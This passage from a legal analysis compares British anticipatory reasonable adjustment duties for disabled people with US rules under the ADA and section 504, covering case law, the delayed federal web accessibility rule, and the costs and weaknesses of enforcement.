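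On appeal in 2026 his barrister, Nick Bano, argued that an ad hoc failure was enough, because once a court has identified a reasonable adjustment, anyone in the class who does not receive it has a claim. Williams, who as a barrister had represented ZH, disagreed. Section 21 of the Act gives a person a claim if the organisation has failed to comply with "that duty" in relation to them, and she reasoned that the duty is to take reasonable steps for the class. An organisation that has taken those steps has not breached the duty, however badly it treated one member of the class.

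Bano thought this would be perverse in the guide dog example, where one employee wrongly turns a blind person away. Williams answered that poor training might show that the organisation had not taken reasonable steps. If the employee acted out of prejudice, the blind person might have a claim for direct discrimination, and might also have one for discrimination arising from disability. The second claim is harder to win because the organisation must have known, or had reason to know, of the disability, and it can try to justify the treatment.

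Williams limited her reading of section 21 to services and public functions, and she did not discuss *Abrahart*. The two High Court judgments are hard to reconcile, because universities also owe their duty to "disabled persons generally". One possible explanation is that Asiimwe asked only for steps that would help everyone in his position, while Abrahart's difficulties called for an individual response.

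Asiimwe won his appeal on a different argument, about proof. The county court judge had reminded herself that she was considering structural issues and "not what went wrong for this particular claimant personally". Williams concluded that the judge had misunderstood *Finnigan* and *Rowley*. A court must judge the steps by the needs of the class, but the claimant's own experience can be evidence of whether those steps work. If an employee turns away a guide dog, the court will probably need to know why, since the employee may have ignored instructions or never been given any. If Northumbria Police had claimed to have a policy of sending interpreters, the court would have had to ask why none came to any of Finnigan's three searches.

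Lambeth had the burden of proving that it had taken reasonable steps, but it offered no evidence of how its system worked in practice. The manager of its temporary accommodation team described the transfer list and the review procedures, and said that Asiimwe's case was a one-off. The council's barrister accepted that the manager had not explained why things went wrong. The council also did not show how long a reassessment usually took, although Asiimwe had waited nearly seven months for his. Bano listed other figures that he thought the council needed, such as how many households were in unsuitable accommodation, for how long, and what proportion included disabled people. The manager could not say how many households there were. Williams held that Lambeth would be expected to explain the failure and say what it indicated about the system, but she did not make Bano's whole list compulsory.

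Bano asked Williams to give judgment for Asiimwe. Williams refused because neither side had a transcript of the manager's evidence and she could not tell exactly what he had said. She quashed the dismissal and sent the case back to the same judge, who must decide again whether Lambeth took reasonable steps. Lambeth may not call new evidence, and the finding that its practice disadvantaged the class stands. Two points in the council's favour also stand. Its policy gave disabled people with care needs reasonable priority on paper, and it did not have to monitor every such person it placed outside the borough. If the manager only asserted that the failure was isolated, it is hard to see how the council can meet its burden of proof.

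After the appeal, organisations have a defence that is sound in principle but hard to use. Williams called a good system that simply fails one person a "relatively unusual or somewhat artificial scenario". Her ruling binds the county courts, where these claims usually start, but the Court of Appeal could still prefer Bano's reading of section 21.

### Classes, evidence and causation

Courts define the class of disabled people according to the barrier at issue. An organisation can make different arrangements for smaller categories within a class, such as deaf people who lip-read, but it has to make them in advance.

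It is less clear how widespread a failure must be to count as a failure towards the class. The Royal Bank of Scotland had worked hard on access at most of its branches, but this did not excuse its Sheffield branch, where steps kept out every wheelchair user. Lambeth failed someone whom its own rules should have helped. Many failures will fall between these two, such as a single badly run office that often ignores requests. Williams set no threshold for when mistakes become a pattern, so outcomes will depend heavily on what each side has to prove.

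In *Finnigan* the Court of Appeal said it was "of critical importance" for a public authority to bring evidence of its normal practice and of its adjustments. After *Asiimwe*, an authority whose system has visibly failed the claimant also needs evidence that the adjustments work. An organisation with a good policy could still lose a case if it does not record how long disabled people wait or what happens to their requests.

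Claimants, however, must show that the failure affected them. ZH's trial judge found that the police would probably not have needed to restrain him if they had consulted his carers, so he received damages. Finnigan had understood the officers without an interpreter, so he received none. Paulley lost his £5,500 in damages because the trial judge had considered only the effect of the strictest policy. A claimant who proposes several adjustments therefore needs the trial judge to decide whether each one would have made a difference.

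## What does American law require before anyone complains?

No American statute contains a general anticipatory duty. Congress and the Department of Justice have written narrower rules. Some require an organisation to find and deal with barriers before any disabled person turns up, while others usually apply only when someone asks. An American judge hearing a case like *Finnigan* would first have to decide which rule covered the barrier.

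Most of the rules come from three provisions. Section 504 binds organisations that receive federal money and, since 1978, federal agencies. Title II of the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) covers state and local government. Title III covers businesses and non-profits that are open to the public, such as shops, hotels and private universities. Courts interpret section 504 and Title II in much the same way.

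| Duty | Who owes it | Does it wait for a request? | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-evaluation and transition plans | Public bodies | No | One-off, in the early 1990s |
| Access to each programme as a whole | Public bodies | No | Fundamental alteration, undue burden |
| Reasonable modification of policies | Public bodies and businesses | Usually, unless the need is obvious | Fundamental alteration |
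| Auxiliary aids for communication | Public bodies and businesses | Usually, though cinemas must stock caption devices | Fundamental alteration, undue burden |
| Accessible new buildings | Public bodies and businesses | No | Structural impracticability |
| Removing barriers from existing buildings | Businesses | No | Removal must be "readily achievable" |
| Accessible websites and apps | Public bodies | No, from 2027 or 2028 | Fundamental alteration, undue burden |

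A step is an undue burden if it would cause the organisation significant difficulty or expense. The fundamental alteration defence resembles the British one. It goes back to 1979, when the Supreme Court held that a North Carolina college did not have to drop clinical training from its nursing course for an applicant with a serious hearing disability.

### Public bodies

*What is a self-evaluation?* explains that Title II gave public bodies until 26 January 1993 to complete a compulsory review of all their operations, including their buildings, policies and procedures, and to correct whatever kept disabled people out. The rule, which CustomsMobile's *Self-evaluation* reproduces, also gave disabled people and their organisations a right to comment. Bodies with 50 or more employees had to keep a record for three years, including the problems they had found and the changes they had made.

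A body of that size also had to write a transition plan by July 1992 if its buildings needed structural work. The Department of Justice's *Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability in State and Local Government Services* (2024) still contains the requirements. The plan had to list the physical obstacles, explain how the body would remove them, set a timetable and name the official in charge. A city responsible for streets had to schedule kerb ramps, starting with the routes to government offices, transport, businesses and workplaces. The building work was due by January 1995.

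These rules require public bodies to look for barriers, which even the British duty does not do explicitly. But the inspection had a single deadline, and the rule does not require another. Individuals also have trouble enforcing it. Federal appeals courts held in 2006, in a case against Boston, and in 2009, in a case against Riverside, California, that private claimants could not sue over a missing or inadequate transition plan. A wheelchair user in Riverside could still sue over a pavement without a ramp.

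The lasting duty is programme access. A public body must run each service so that, "when viewed in its entirety", disabled people can readily use it, but it need not make every building accessible. A council could move a meeting to an accessible hall, visit people at home or assign staff to help them, though it must give priority to methods that keep disabled and non-disabled people together. This is looser than the test the Court of Appeal applied to the Royal Bank of Scotland's Sheffield branch, where the bank could not rely on access to its other branches. Compliance can still be expensive. In 2002 a federal appeals court held that Sacramento's pavements were themselves a programme, and the city settled by promising a fifth of its annual transport fund to accessible pavements and crossings for up to 30 years.

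Programme access also protects people whom a body may not think of as its users. Public schools must make graduation ceremonies, plays and parent-teacher meetings accessible to disabled parents, as the Justice Department explained in guidance reprinted in the Code of Federal Regulations (2016).

Several other Title II rules apply to policies. A public body must make reasonable modifications when necessary to avoid discrimination. It must not use eligibility criteria that "screen out or tend to screen out" any class of disabled people unless it can show that the criteria are necessary for the service. It cannot avoid these duties by hiring a contractor, because the ban on discriminatory methods of administration also covers contractual arrangements. The text of these rules does not mention a request, but courts have required one, mainly for modifications.

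Communication duties depend more on the individual. A public body must communicate as effectively with disabled people as with everyone else, and must give "primary consideration" to the aid that the person asks for. A town clerk can't do that before meeting the person. But emergency telephone lines must give direct access to people who call by text telephone, which an emergency service could hardly arrange after the call came in.

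When a public body claims undue burden, its head, or someone the head has chosen, must consider all the resources available for the service and write down the reasons for the claim. The body has the burden of proof, and it must still take any other step that would give disabled people the service without an undue burden. In Britain, by contrast, an organisation that never considered a barrier can assemble its defence afterwards, as the Royal Bank of Scotland tried to do.

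### Businesses

Title III is strictest about new buildings, where access costs least to provide. Businesses must follow detailed federal design standards for new buildings first occupied after 26 January 1993. Doorways, for example, must have a clear opening of at least 32 inches. The only general excuse is that the terrain makes access structurally impracticable, which is rare. Alterations to older buildings must also be accessible as far as is feasible. Disputes about new buildings are often about measurements, so a claimant does not have to persuade a judge that a wider door would have been reasonable.

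Existing premises have a lighter duty because refitting them may be expensive, according to the Justice Department manual reproduced in *Readily Achievable Barrier Removal* (2015). A business must remove a barrier only if removal is "readily achievable", meaning it can be done easily, without much difficulty or expense. Examples in the regulation, part of which appears in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Auxiliary aids and services* (2023), include installing ramps, moving shelves and furniture, widening doors and adding raised markings to lift buttons. If a shop cannot readily remove a barrier, it must serve customers in another readily achievable way, such as at the kerb.

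The duty applies without any request, and Corada's *Removal of Barriers*, which reproduces the department's analysis, describes it as continuing. But it does not require much, because a step may be too difficult to be readily achievable even if it falls well short of an undue burden. The lift the Sheffield judge ordered would probably have been too expensive to pass this test.

Businesses must also provide auxiliary aids, such as interpreters, Braille or screen-reading software, unless doing so would impose an undue burden or fundamentally alter the service. They should consult the disabled person where possible, but they make the final choice as long as the method works. Customers therefore have less say than people dealing with public bodies.

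In most settings a business learns which aid to provide when it meets the customer. Hotels with televisions in five or more guest rooms must supply caption decoders only "upon request". But cinemas must prepare for deaf and blind customers before they arrive. A cinema with one screen showing digital films must stock at least four captioning devices, and one with 16 or more screens needs at least 12. Cinemas must also have equipment that plays audio description, keep a member of staff on hand who can work the devices, and give public notice of which films have these features.

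The cinema rule is more exact than anything in the Equality Act. A cinema manager can count the devices, and a deaf customer can show that some are missing without arguing over what was foreseeable. But someone has to write such a rule for each kind of barrier, and this one took effect in 2018, 28 years after the ADA became law.

### What courts have required in advance

Where no detailed rule exists, claimants have to rely on the general ban on discrimination, and the Supreme Court limited that argument early. In 1980 Tennessee planned to save money by cutting the number of hospital days it paid for each year from 20 to 14 for each person on Medicaid, the public health programme for people with low incomes. In a recent year, 27.4% of disabled patients in the programme had needed more than 14 days, compared with 7.8% of other patients. Disabled patients sued under section 504.

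In *Alexander v. Choate* (1985), Justice Marshall wrote for the Supreme Court that Congress saw disability discrimination as mostly the result of "thoughtlessness and indifference" rather than hostility. The Court assumed that section 504 covered at least some unintended harm, and held that disabled people must have "meaningful access" to a public benefit. It still ruled unanimously for Tennessee, which planned to limit Medicaid coverage to 14 days of hospital care a year. Disabled patients could use the same 14 days as everyone else, and the state did not have to redesign the benefit because some of them needed more.

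Marshall also refused to make public bodies study the effects of their decisions on disabled people in advance. He wrote that Congress would have given some sign if it had wanted "Handicapped Impact Statements". The later self-evaluation rule required one such study, but *Choate* is a large part of why American public bodies have no general duty like the British public sector equality duty.

*Tennessee v. Lane* (2004) concerned physical barriers to courthouse access. George Lane, who used a wheelchair, had to answer criminal charges on the second floor of a county courthouse that had no lift. He crawled up two flights of stairs to get there. When he returned for another hearing, he refused to crawl or let officers carry him, and was arrested for failing to appear. Another claimant, the court reporter Beverly Jones, lost work because she could not get into several courthouses.

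Tennessee argued that the Constitution protected it from their claims for damages. By five votes to four, the Supreme Court held that Congress could make states liable in cases about access to the courts. Justice Stevens reasoned that failing to accommodate disabled people often has the same practical effect as shutting them out, so Congress could require states to take reasonable steps to address barriers. He noted that a state can often comply cheaply, for example by moving a hearing to an accessible room. The ruling let the claims go ahead without deciding whether Tennessee had broken the law.

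A group can also use section 504 to challenge a barrier that has existed for more than a century. The American Council of the Blind sued the Treasury because every American banknote was the same size and had nothing on it a blind person could feel. The government answered that blind people managed by folding notes, using electronic readers or trusting shop assistants. In *American Council of the Blind v. Paulson* (2008), a federal appeals court in Washington compared this argument to telling people who cannot walk that a building is accessible because they could crawl in or ask strangers for help. The court found that many other countries had made their notes distinguishable and that the Treasury had not shown that doing so would be an undue burden.

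The remedy was slow. The trial court ordered the Treasury to make each note except the $1 bill accessible when it next redesigned that note. The government scheduled the first note with a raised feature, a new $10 bill, for 2026, 18 years after the appeal. In the meantime, it has given out free electronic readers.

### Planning for emergencies and prisoners

The nearest American equivalent of *Finnigan* is a 2011 federal ruling on emergency planning in Los Angeles. The city had plans for earthquakes and fires, but they included almost nothing on how to warn, evacuate or shelter disabled residents. The city said it would help them case by case when an emergency came. The judge rejected that argument without a trial, reasoning that emergency plans are meant to avoid improvised requests for help in the middle of a disaster. The city had to revise its plans. Two years later, Dyson reached a similar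 conclusion about Northumbria Police in *Finnigan*.

New York was a harder case because its planning was in many ways impressive. Two disability organisations and individual residents sued after Hurricane Irene in 2011, on behalf of a class of about 900,000 disabled people, and Hurricane Sandy struck before the trial. Judge Jesse Furman heard that the city had no proper plan for evacuating disabled people from tall buildings, could not say which shelters were accessible, and relied on public transport that many disabled people could not use. In November 2013 he held that the city had broken Title II and section 504. He attributed this to "benign neglect", a phrase from *Choate*, rather than intentional discrimination.

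The city settled in 2014, agreeing to make about 60 shelters accessible, with room for some 120,000 disabled people, and to work on evacuating high-rise buildings. The case benefited disabled New Yorkers who had not yet been harmed, which the British right to sue would not easily allow.

*Pierce v. District of Columbia* (2015) shows how far a court can go for one person. William Pierce, who was profoundly deaf and communicated in American Sign Language, spent 51 days in a Washington prison in 2012. Staff knew he was deaf but never assessed what he needed. They relied on lip-reading and written notes, although written English was difficult for him. They did not provide an interpreter for his medical appointments and classes. The District argued that staff had communicated with him well enough.

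Judge Ketanji Brown Jackson, who later joined the Supreme Court, ruled for Pierce before trial. She held that a prison must assess the needs of an inmate it knows is disabled, whether or not the inmate makes a specific request. She thought prisoners had especially little ability to arrange help for themselves. A jury later awarded Pierce $70,000. The duty is reactive in the British sense, since it began when staff knew about Pierce, but it makes the prison responsible for asking what the inmate needs. Because a trial court made the decision, it does not bind other judges.

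Litigation over White House briefings is an almost exact counterpart to *Rowley*. In September 2020 a federal judge in Washington ordered the White House to include a visible ASL interpreter in broadcasts of its Covid-19 briefings. The practice lapsed in January 2025, and the National Association of the Deaf sued again. The government offered captions and transcripts, which are of little use to deaf people who don't read English well. In November 2025 Judge Amir Ali ordered the White House to provide ASL interpretation at scheduled briefings by the president or press secretary while the case continued. This order covered future briefings, whereas the claimant in *Rowley* won over two past ones.

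### When a disabled person has to ask

Most claims for a reasonable modification are less ambitious, and these can fail for lack of a request. In 2006 the federal appeals court in Boston explained, in a case brought by a New Hampshire prisoner with motor neurone disease, that the duty usually begins with a request, though different rules may apply if the need is obvious. The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, had stated the exceptions more fully in 2001, in the case of a man with a severe hearing impairment who wanted live transcription at his divorce trial. Under that ruling, a public body has notice if the person asks, if the need is obvious, or if a statute or regulation already requires the accommodation. The last of these is why so much depends on detailed rules, since a regulation on kerb ramps, for example, gives a public body notice before anyone asks.

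The "obvious" test can be hard to meet. In *Windham v. Harris County* (2017), sheriff's deputies in Texas suspected that a driver was impaired and tested his eye movements, which required him to hold his head upright. He had a condition that narrowed the spinal canal in his neck, and he said the test injured him. The appeals court held that knowing of a diagnosis was not enough. His disability, the limitation it caused and the accommodation he needed all had to be "open, obvious, and apparent" to the deputies, and they were not. A British court would ask instead whether the police should have foreseen that people with neck conditions could not safely take the test, though the driver would still have to prove that it harmed him.

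Knowledge also matters to damages. Under Title II and section 504, courts can order a public body to change its practices without finding that anyone meant to discriminate. Damages usually require deliberate indifference, meaning that officials knew harm to someone's rights was substantially likely and failed to act. A public body may therefore have a duty before anyone complains, but it usually owes damages only if someone had complained or its officials otherwise knew of the danger.

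Some courts required schoolchildren to prove even more. Ava Tharpe, a Minnesota teenager with epilepsy, had so many seizures in the mornings that she could not start school before noon. Her school refused to teach her in the evening, so she received about four and a quarter hours of teaching a day, compared with six and a half for other pupils. Lower courts rejected her ADA and section 504 claims because she had not shown "bad faith or gross misjudgment". In *A.J.T. v. Osseo Area Schools* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously held that pupils need only meet the standard that applies to other disabled claimants. It left open what that standard should be, and two justices suggested that a stricter test might be right for everyone. Two others thought that requiring proof of a bad motive would contradict the statutes, since a building without a ramp excludes wheelchair users whatever the architect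 intended.

### Websites and apps

Title III lists types of "public accommodation" such as restaurants, cinemas and grocery shops. Congress wrote the list in 1990 and did not mention websites, so courts have had to decide whether a blind customer can sue over one.

Guillermo Robles, who is blind, could not order a pizza from Domino's website or app with his screen-reading software. In *Robles v. Domino's Pizza* (2019), the Ninth Circuit let him sue because the website and app connected customers to physical restaurants. Domino's argued that it could not have known what to do because the Justice Department had never issued technical standards. The court said the company had been on notice since 1996 that its online services must communicate effectively with disabled customers. In 2021 the trial judge awarded Robles $4,000 under California law and ordered Domino's to bring the website up to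 a recognised accessibility standard.

Juan Carlos Gil, also blind, could not use the supermarket chain Winn-Dixie's website to refill prescriptions or link coupons to his loyalty card. He won at trial in 2017, but in April 2021 a different appeals court, the Eleventh Circuit, reversed the decision by two votes to one. It held that a website is not itself a place of public accommodation, and that this one did not stop Gil from using the shops, since it sold nothing and he could refill prescriptions in person. The court withdrew its opinion in December 2021 because the trial court's order had expired, so *Gil v. Winn-Dixie* is no longer binding, though other courts in the region can still follow its reasoning. Some courts elsewhere have taken a third view, that a business can be covered even without physical premises.

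The disagreement continues. In *Accessibility Legal Update August 2026*, Nakata (2026) found three digital access decisions of interest that month. None made new law, and the outcome of a case depended on where the claimant had filed it. A national retailer's duty to its blind customers therefore varies with the court.

The Justice Department has tried to settle the matter for public bodies with a rule. It first consulted on web standards for public bodies and businesses together in 2010, split the work into two projects in 2015 and dropped both in 2017. It revived the project for public bodies in 2023 and published a final rule in April 2024. Websites and apps that a public body provides itself or through a contractor must meet Level AA of the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG) 2.1, a technical standard that the World Wide Web Consortium published in 2018. Level AA has 50 requirements.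 For example, images need text descriptions, recorded videos need captions, and visitors must be able to use a page with only a keyboard.

A public body can offer a separate accessible version only if technical or legal limits make it impossible to make the original accessible. The rule exempts some material, including archived pages, old social media posts, and most documents that were online before the compliance date, unless people need them to use a current service. It also exempts password-protected documents about a particular person or account, such as a water bill. A blind resident may still have to ask for a readable copy of that bill, whereas in the EHRC's example the benefits office should have foreseen the need for Braille letters.

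Larger public bodies were due to comply on 24 April 2026. Four days earlier, the Department of Justice postponed the date in *Extension of Compliance Dates for Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* (2026). Bodies serving 50,000 people or more now have until 26 April 2027. Smaller ones, and special districts such as water authorities, have until 26 April 2028. *Web accessibility is becoming a buying requirement for US government software* (Nordqvist, 2026) still gave those dates in late November.

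The department said it had overestimated the staff and technology available to public bodies. It wrote that generative AI could not yet reliably repair inaccessible content at scale, and that public bodies were using it to produce more content that might be inaccessible. The department also feared lawsuits, which private claimants can bring even if it does not enforce the rule. Disability and accessibility organisations had opposed any delay, arguing that the rule followed 14 years of consultation and that even complex learning software can be accessible if its designers consider access from the start.

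The financial case for the delay is weaker than it looks. The department estimated savings of $2.8 billion over ten years, but by its own figures about $1.7 billion of this is a year of running costs that public bodies avoid because their accessible websites arrive a year late. It could not quantify what disabled people lose in that year, though it conceded that some "may need to request accessible versions" of documents and wait. The general Title II duties continue during that year, but the delay leaves disabled people relying on a reactive duty instead of the anticipatory one in the 2024 rule.

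The Justice Department has announced plans to propose further changes to cut the cost of the rule, according to the National Association of Counties' *DOJ rule grants extension on ADA web-based accessibility requirements* (2026). The Department of Health and Human Services' *Extension of Compliance Dates for Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* (2026) also delayed the web requirements for organisations that department funds, to May 2027 for those with 15 or more employees and May 2028 for the rest. Businesses still have no web rule under Title III, and the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *DOJ Extends Title II ADA Web Accessibility Rule Compliance Deadlines* (2026) suggests that the Title II delay may influence any future one.

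### Britain and America compared

| | Britain (services and public functions) | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Foreseeable disadvantage to disabled people | Varies: a new building, an existing barrier, a set date, a request or an obvious need |
| Class | The claimant must show disadvantage to a class, and then to themselves | The claimant's own exclusion is often enough, and class actions can challenge a whole system |
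| Defence | The step was not reasonable to have to take, would fundamentally alter the service or was beyond the body's powers | Fundamental alteration or undue burden; in existing business premises, removal was not readily achievable |
| Remedy | Damages, including for injury to feelings; orders to alter premises are rare | Mainly court orders; private claimants get no damages under Title III, and under Title II and section 504 they usually need to show deliberate indifference |

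Allen received damages for injury to feelings as well as his lift, but an American customer suing a bank under Title III could win only the removal of a barrier and legal costs, unless state law also provided compensation, as California's did for Robles. In 2022 the Supreme Court ruled out damages for emotional distress under section 504, and lower courts have generally applied the same limit to Title II.

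American claimants can, however, sue earlier. Under Title III, people who know that a business does not intend to comply need not make a "futile gesture" by trying to get in. In Britain, a wheelchair user who stays at home because a café's website mentions a step would have to argue that being deterred was itself a disadvantage. A British equivalent of the New York class would find it even harder to sue over a plan for a storm that had not happened, although it might be able to seek judicial review under the public sector equality duty.

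The British duty adapts more easily to new barriers. The EHRC can treat a law firm's unreadable website as a likely breach, even though Parliament did not write the duty with websites particularly in mind. American public bodies had no technical standard for websites until 2024, and none has to meet it before April 2027.

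## How well have these duties worked?

In 2017, 18 years after British shops first had to plan for disabled customers, the EHRC reported that disabled people still faced significant barriers to services and public functions. Lawson notes that in a survey for a 2025 House of Commons Transport Committee report, almost 90% of respondents said access barriers made journeys difficult often, most of the time or always. The survey probably attracted people with bad journeys to describe, and separate rules govern the design of buses and trains. Neither finding shows what access would have been like without the duty, but both suggest the duty has fallen well short of its aim.

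Lawson and Orchard give three main reasons. Few people know that the duty exists, it is hard to tell what counts as reasonable, and enforcement is weak. They consider weak enforcement the most urgent problem.

### Who knows about the duty?

In 2016 a House of Lords committee reported that "witness after witness" had described widespread ignorance of the rules on reasonable adjustments, among both disabled people and the organisations that had to comply. Many service providers did not know the duty was anticipatory. Some regarded adjustments as "favouritism" or "perks". A House of Commons committee found similar ignorance among planning authorities a year later. Scholars have also paid the duty little attention. A 2014 book on equality law by Bob Hepple, a leading authority, covers it in two pages.

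The Lords committee wanted the EHRC to write a separate statutory code on reasonable adjustments. The EHRC cannot issue a statutory code unless ministers lay it before Parliament, and for years they were unwilling to do so. In 2019 the EHRC instead published informal guidance, but only for disabled people, not for the organisations that owe the duty. The Services Code that took effect in August 2026 is the first new edition in 15 years, and it still covers all the protected characteristics together. Lawson and Orchard also want Parliament to give the duty its own section of the Equality Act, with a title that mentions it.

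### What does it cost to sue?

British courts hear very few of these cases. In 2020 a claimant's solicitor estimated that there were about 100 discrimination cases a year outside employment. The estimate seems to include every ground of discrimination, not just disability. No official figure exists, and county courts do not routinely publish their judgments.

Such a low number could mean that most organisations comply, but the cost of suing is a more likely explanation. In 2019 the EHRC said it spent an average of about £28,000 on each discrimination case it supported, including legal advice, representation and court fees. The £6,500 that Allen won from the Royal Bank of Scotland would have covered less than a quarter of that.

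The greater financial risk for claimants is losing, since winners can usually recover most of their legal costs from the other side. In the county court, the loser normally pays the winner's costs as well as their own, and one witness told a Commons committee that a costs order there could be large enough "to wipe out the cost of somebody's home". Employment tribunals make such orders only exceptionally, for example when someone has behaved unreasonably.

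Claimants used to be able to insure against having to pay the defendant's costs, and recover the premium from the defendant if they won. They could also recover the "success fee" charged by a lawyer working on a no-win, no-fee basis. A 2012 Act stopped them from recovering either. For personal injury claims, the government introduced a replacement called qualified one-way costs shifting, under which a claimant who loses does not normally pay the defendant's costs. It did not extend this protection to discrimination claims. Andrew Hogan, a barrister, wrote that his disability cases in the county court "fell off a cliff" after 2013.

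Even modest costs can deter people from bringing claims. Employment tribunal claims fell sharply when the government charged fees for them. The Supreme Court ruled the fees unlawful in 2017, and claims rose from about 4,200 in one quarter of 2014–15 to 8,173 in one quarter of 2017–18. County courts still charge fees in discrimination cases.

Esther Leighton, a disability campaigner who uses a wheelchair, tried to force the government to extend costs protection. In February 2020 the High Court dismissed her claim because ministers had not yet made a decision it could review. Her solicitors, DPG, report in *Disability campaigners call on justice minister to protect people discriminated against* that the court acknowledged the costs rules were stopping people from enforcing their rights. The government delayed mainly because it lacked statistics on the effect of the 2012 Act. Lawson and Orchard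 call this perverse, since the statistics are missing partly because the courts do not report these cases.

The Ministry of Justice then asked for evidence in *Costs protection in discrimination claims*, a consultation that closed in February 2025, and promised a response "in due course". In March 2026 claimants and lawyers were still asking Parliament for the same protection. The following month the minister Timms (2026) published *Disability*, a written answer on how disabled people can enforce their rights. It pointed to a free helpline and the EHRC but did not mention costs. The helpline does not give legal advice, and the EHRC supports only cases of strategic or wider significance.

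The House of Commons Justice Committee's *Access to Justice engagement event, Monday 9 March 2026* (2026) records what claimants and lawyers said. Firms turned down hundreds of enquiries for each case they accepted, and most claimants represented themselves. Some began in the small claims track, where the financial risk is low, but the court then moved their case to a track where they might have to pay the other side's costs. One claimant withdrew for this reason. Participants also described court buildings with unreliable hearing loops, doors that did not open automatically and staff who objected to assistance dogs. These accounts come from a single event, but they fit the earlier evidence.

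For several years, most people seeking legal aid for a discrimination case had to apply by telephone first. The EHRC concluded that this breached the anticipatory duty because many people with hearing impairments, learning difficulties or mental health conditions struggled to use the service. The government made the telephone route optional in May 2020.

Claimants who reach court may find a judge with little experience of the duty. The county court judges in *Roads* and *Asiimwe* both misunderstood what they had to decide, and the claimants had to appeal. In 2020 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended that employment judges sometimes hear county court discrimination cases. Lawson and Orchard doubt that this would help much here, because employment judges know the reactive duty well but the anticipatory duty does not apply in their tribunals.

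### What does winning change?

An injunction can remove a barrier for everyone, as the order for a lift did in Allen's case, yet courts seldom grant one. Lawson and Orchard found one later example, a 2020 order by York County Court against a restaurant. The Lords committee thought that many claimants and their lawyers did not know they could ask for an injunction. Asking can be expensive, because a claimant will often need an expert to say what work is possible. An injunction must relate to the particular complaint, so it is unlikely to require staff training. County courts have no power to recommend wider changes to an organisation or its industry.

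Some claimants negotiate for change instead. In 2026 Doug Paulley, the claimant in the bus case, went to Leeds County Court over three failures by the train operator GTR, including a week of trouble booking an accessible taxi and a train that reached London Bridge with nobody there to give the promised help. GTR admitted liability. According to Accessible Link's *A sunny day in court*, written by a transport consultant who attended the hearing, the company offered up to £20,000. Paulley accepted half in return for legal undertakings (formal promises about future conduct) and refused to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Few claimants could afford to give up so much. Since April 2026, awards for injury to feelings in less serious cases have ranged from £1,300 to £12,600.

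The EHRC could reduce the burden on individuals, since it can act against unlawful practices without waiting for anyone to sue. Parliamentary committees have criticised it for using these powers too little and concentrating on individual cases. Lack of money is part of the reason. The EHRC's budget fell from £70.3 million in 2007 to £17.1 million in 2022–23. Its core funding was already £17.1 million in 2015–16, so inflation has reduced its real value since then. The Disability Rights Commission, one of three bodies that the EHRC replaced, had £21.2 million for disability alone in 2006–07.

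The public sector equality duty does not solve the problem either. Organisations as well as individuals can use it to challenge a decision before anyone suffers harm, but they normally have only three months to do so. They may not learn of the decision in time, and few disability charities can afford a High Court case. A public body can also defeat the claim by giving proper thought to equality after the case has begun, as the government did in *Rowley*.

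American claimants face less financial risk because a business that loses an ADA case usually has to pay their lawyers, and they rarely have to pay the business's lawyers if they lose. Claimants file thousands of access lawsuits in federal courts every year, and some people sue one business after another. Businesses complain that these cases often end in a quick payment to lawyers and little improvement in access. But repeat litigation is also a predictable result of relying on private claimants to enforce the law, especially when Title III gives them no damages. The Attorney General can also sue, and courts can impose fines in those cases.

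Even a large number of lawsuits is not systematic enforcement. Jonas-Sébastien Beaudry, a Canadian legal scholar whom Lawson quotes, wrote that Canada's discrimination law left disability justice "partially hostage to chance". A business had to change only if someone happened to encounter the barrier and complain.

### Is "reasonable" too vague?

Richard Epstein, an American law professor, argued in 1992 that the duty to accommodate disabled workers should be abolished for its vagueness alone. In his view, employers cannot be confident they are complying if nobody can say in advance what the law requires, and this uncertainty encourages lawsuits. Epstein was writing about employment, but Lawson and Orchard expect he would object to the services duty in the same way.

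Abigail Pearson, a British legal scholar, criticized the same word in 2014 because it allows too much exclusion. Under a test of reasonableness, the starting point is a world built for non-disabled people, and the question is how much of it disabled people may fairly expect to change. Judges who may know little about disability decide the answer. She would replace the anticipatory duty with a right to "rightful access" that has no exception for unreasonable steps or undue burdens.

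Lawson and Orchard defend the flexible standard against both critics. It lets the same duty apply to a village shop and a supermarket chain, taking account of what each can afford, and to nearly every service and public function. An unlimited right would probably have to apply to fewer organisations, or courts would have to decide what counts as access, which would bring back much of the uncertainty. Epstein's argument would also count against the law of negligence, which also relies on a standard of reasonable care. Vagueness is still a real problem, because claimants who cannot predict the result will hesitate to risk their homes on it.

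Section 22 of the Equality Act lets ministers reduce the uncertainty by making regulations that specify some steps that are always reasonable. Campaigners asked the Lords committee for rules that shops and restaurants must admit assistance dogs, and for clear duties towards people who use British Sign Language. The committee refused, fearing that fixed rules would make the duty less flexible. Lawson and Orchard find this argument convincing for reactive duties, which have to fit one person's circumstances, but much less so for a duty owed to a group. For example, a restaurant can know that it should admit guide dogs before it meets any particular owner.

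### How do fixed standards age?

The only British regulations on what is reasonable show how a fixed rule can go wrong. Since 2010, they have given service providers a ten-year exemption from altering a feature installed to help people get into or use a building, as long as the feature complied with Part M, the access section of the building regulations.

Suppose a shop installs a lift that complies with Part M, and a few years later many customers use wheelchairs too large for it. Even if the company could easily afford a new lift, a customer could not use the reasonable adjustment duty to demand one until the ten-year exemption ended. In 2017 the Commons Women and Equalities Committee criticised the exemption because Part M was already badly out of date. The exemption is fairly narrow, but it gives organisations legal protection for meeting a standard that may no longer provide good access.

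The 2018 regulations on public sector websites and apps use a standard differently. They require content to be "perceivable, operable, understandable and robust", which a public body can achieve by meeting Level AA of the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG). Each body must publish a statement explaining where its website falls short and how to get help. Government staff test samples of websites without waiting for a complaint. A failure counts as a breach of the reasonable adjustment duty, and the EHRC can enforce it. Meeting the standard does not give a website ten years of protection.

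In the monitoring results from 2021, virtually none of the websites that staff tested complied fully. After staff reported the problems, 59% of the owners took action to fix them, though this does not mean that 59% of the websites became fully accessible. Reporting the problems probably achieved more than a county court claim would, and no disabled person had to pay for it. The rules do not apply to private companies, and government plans to strengthen the requirements for private websites appear to have stalled.

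Other British access rules have had mixed results:

| Rule | How it is enforced | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Design standards for buses, coaches and trains | Vehicles need a certificate before they can carry passengers | Virtually all buses and coaches complied by 2021, and the vast majority of trains by 2025 |
| Taxi drivers' duties to wheelchair users and people with assistance dogs | Criminal prosecution | Far fewer prosecutions than complaints, with wide local differences (2025) |
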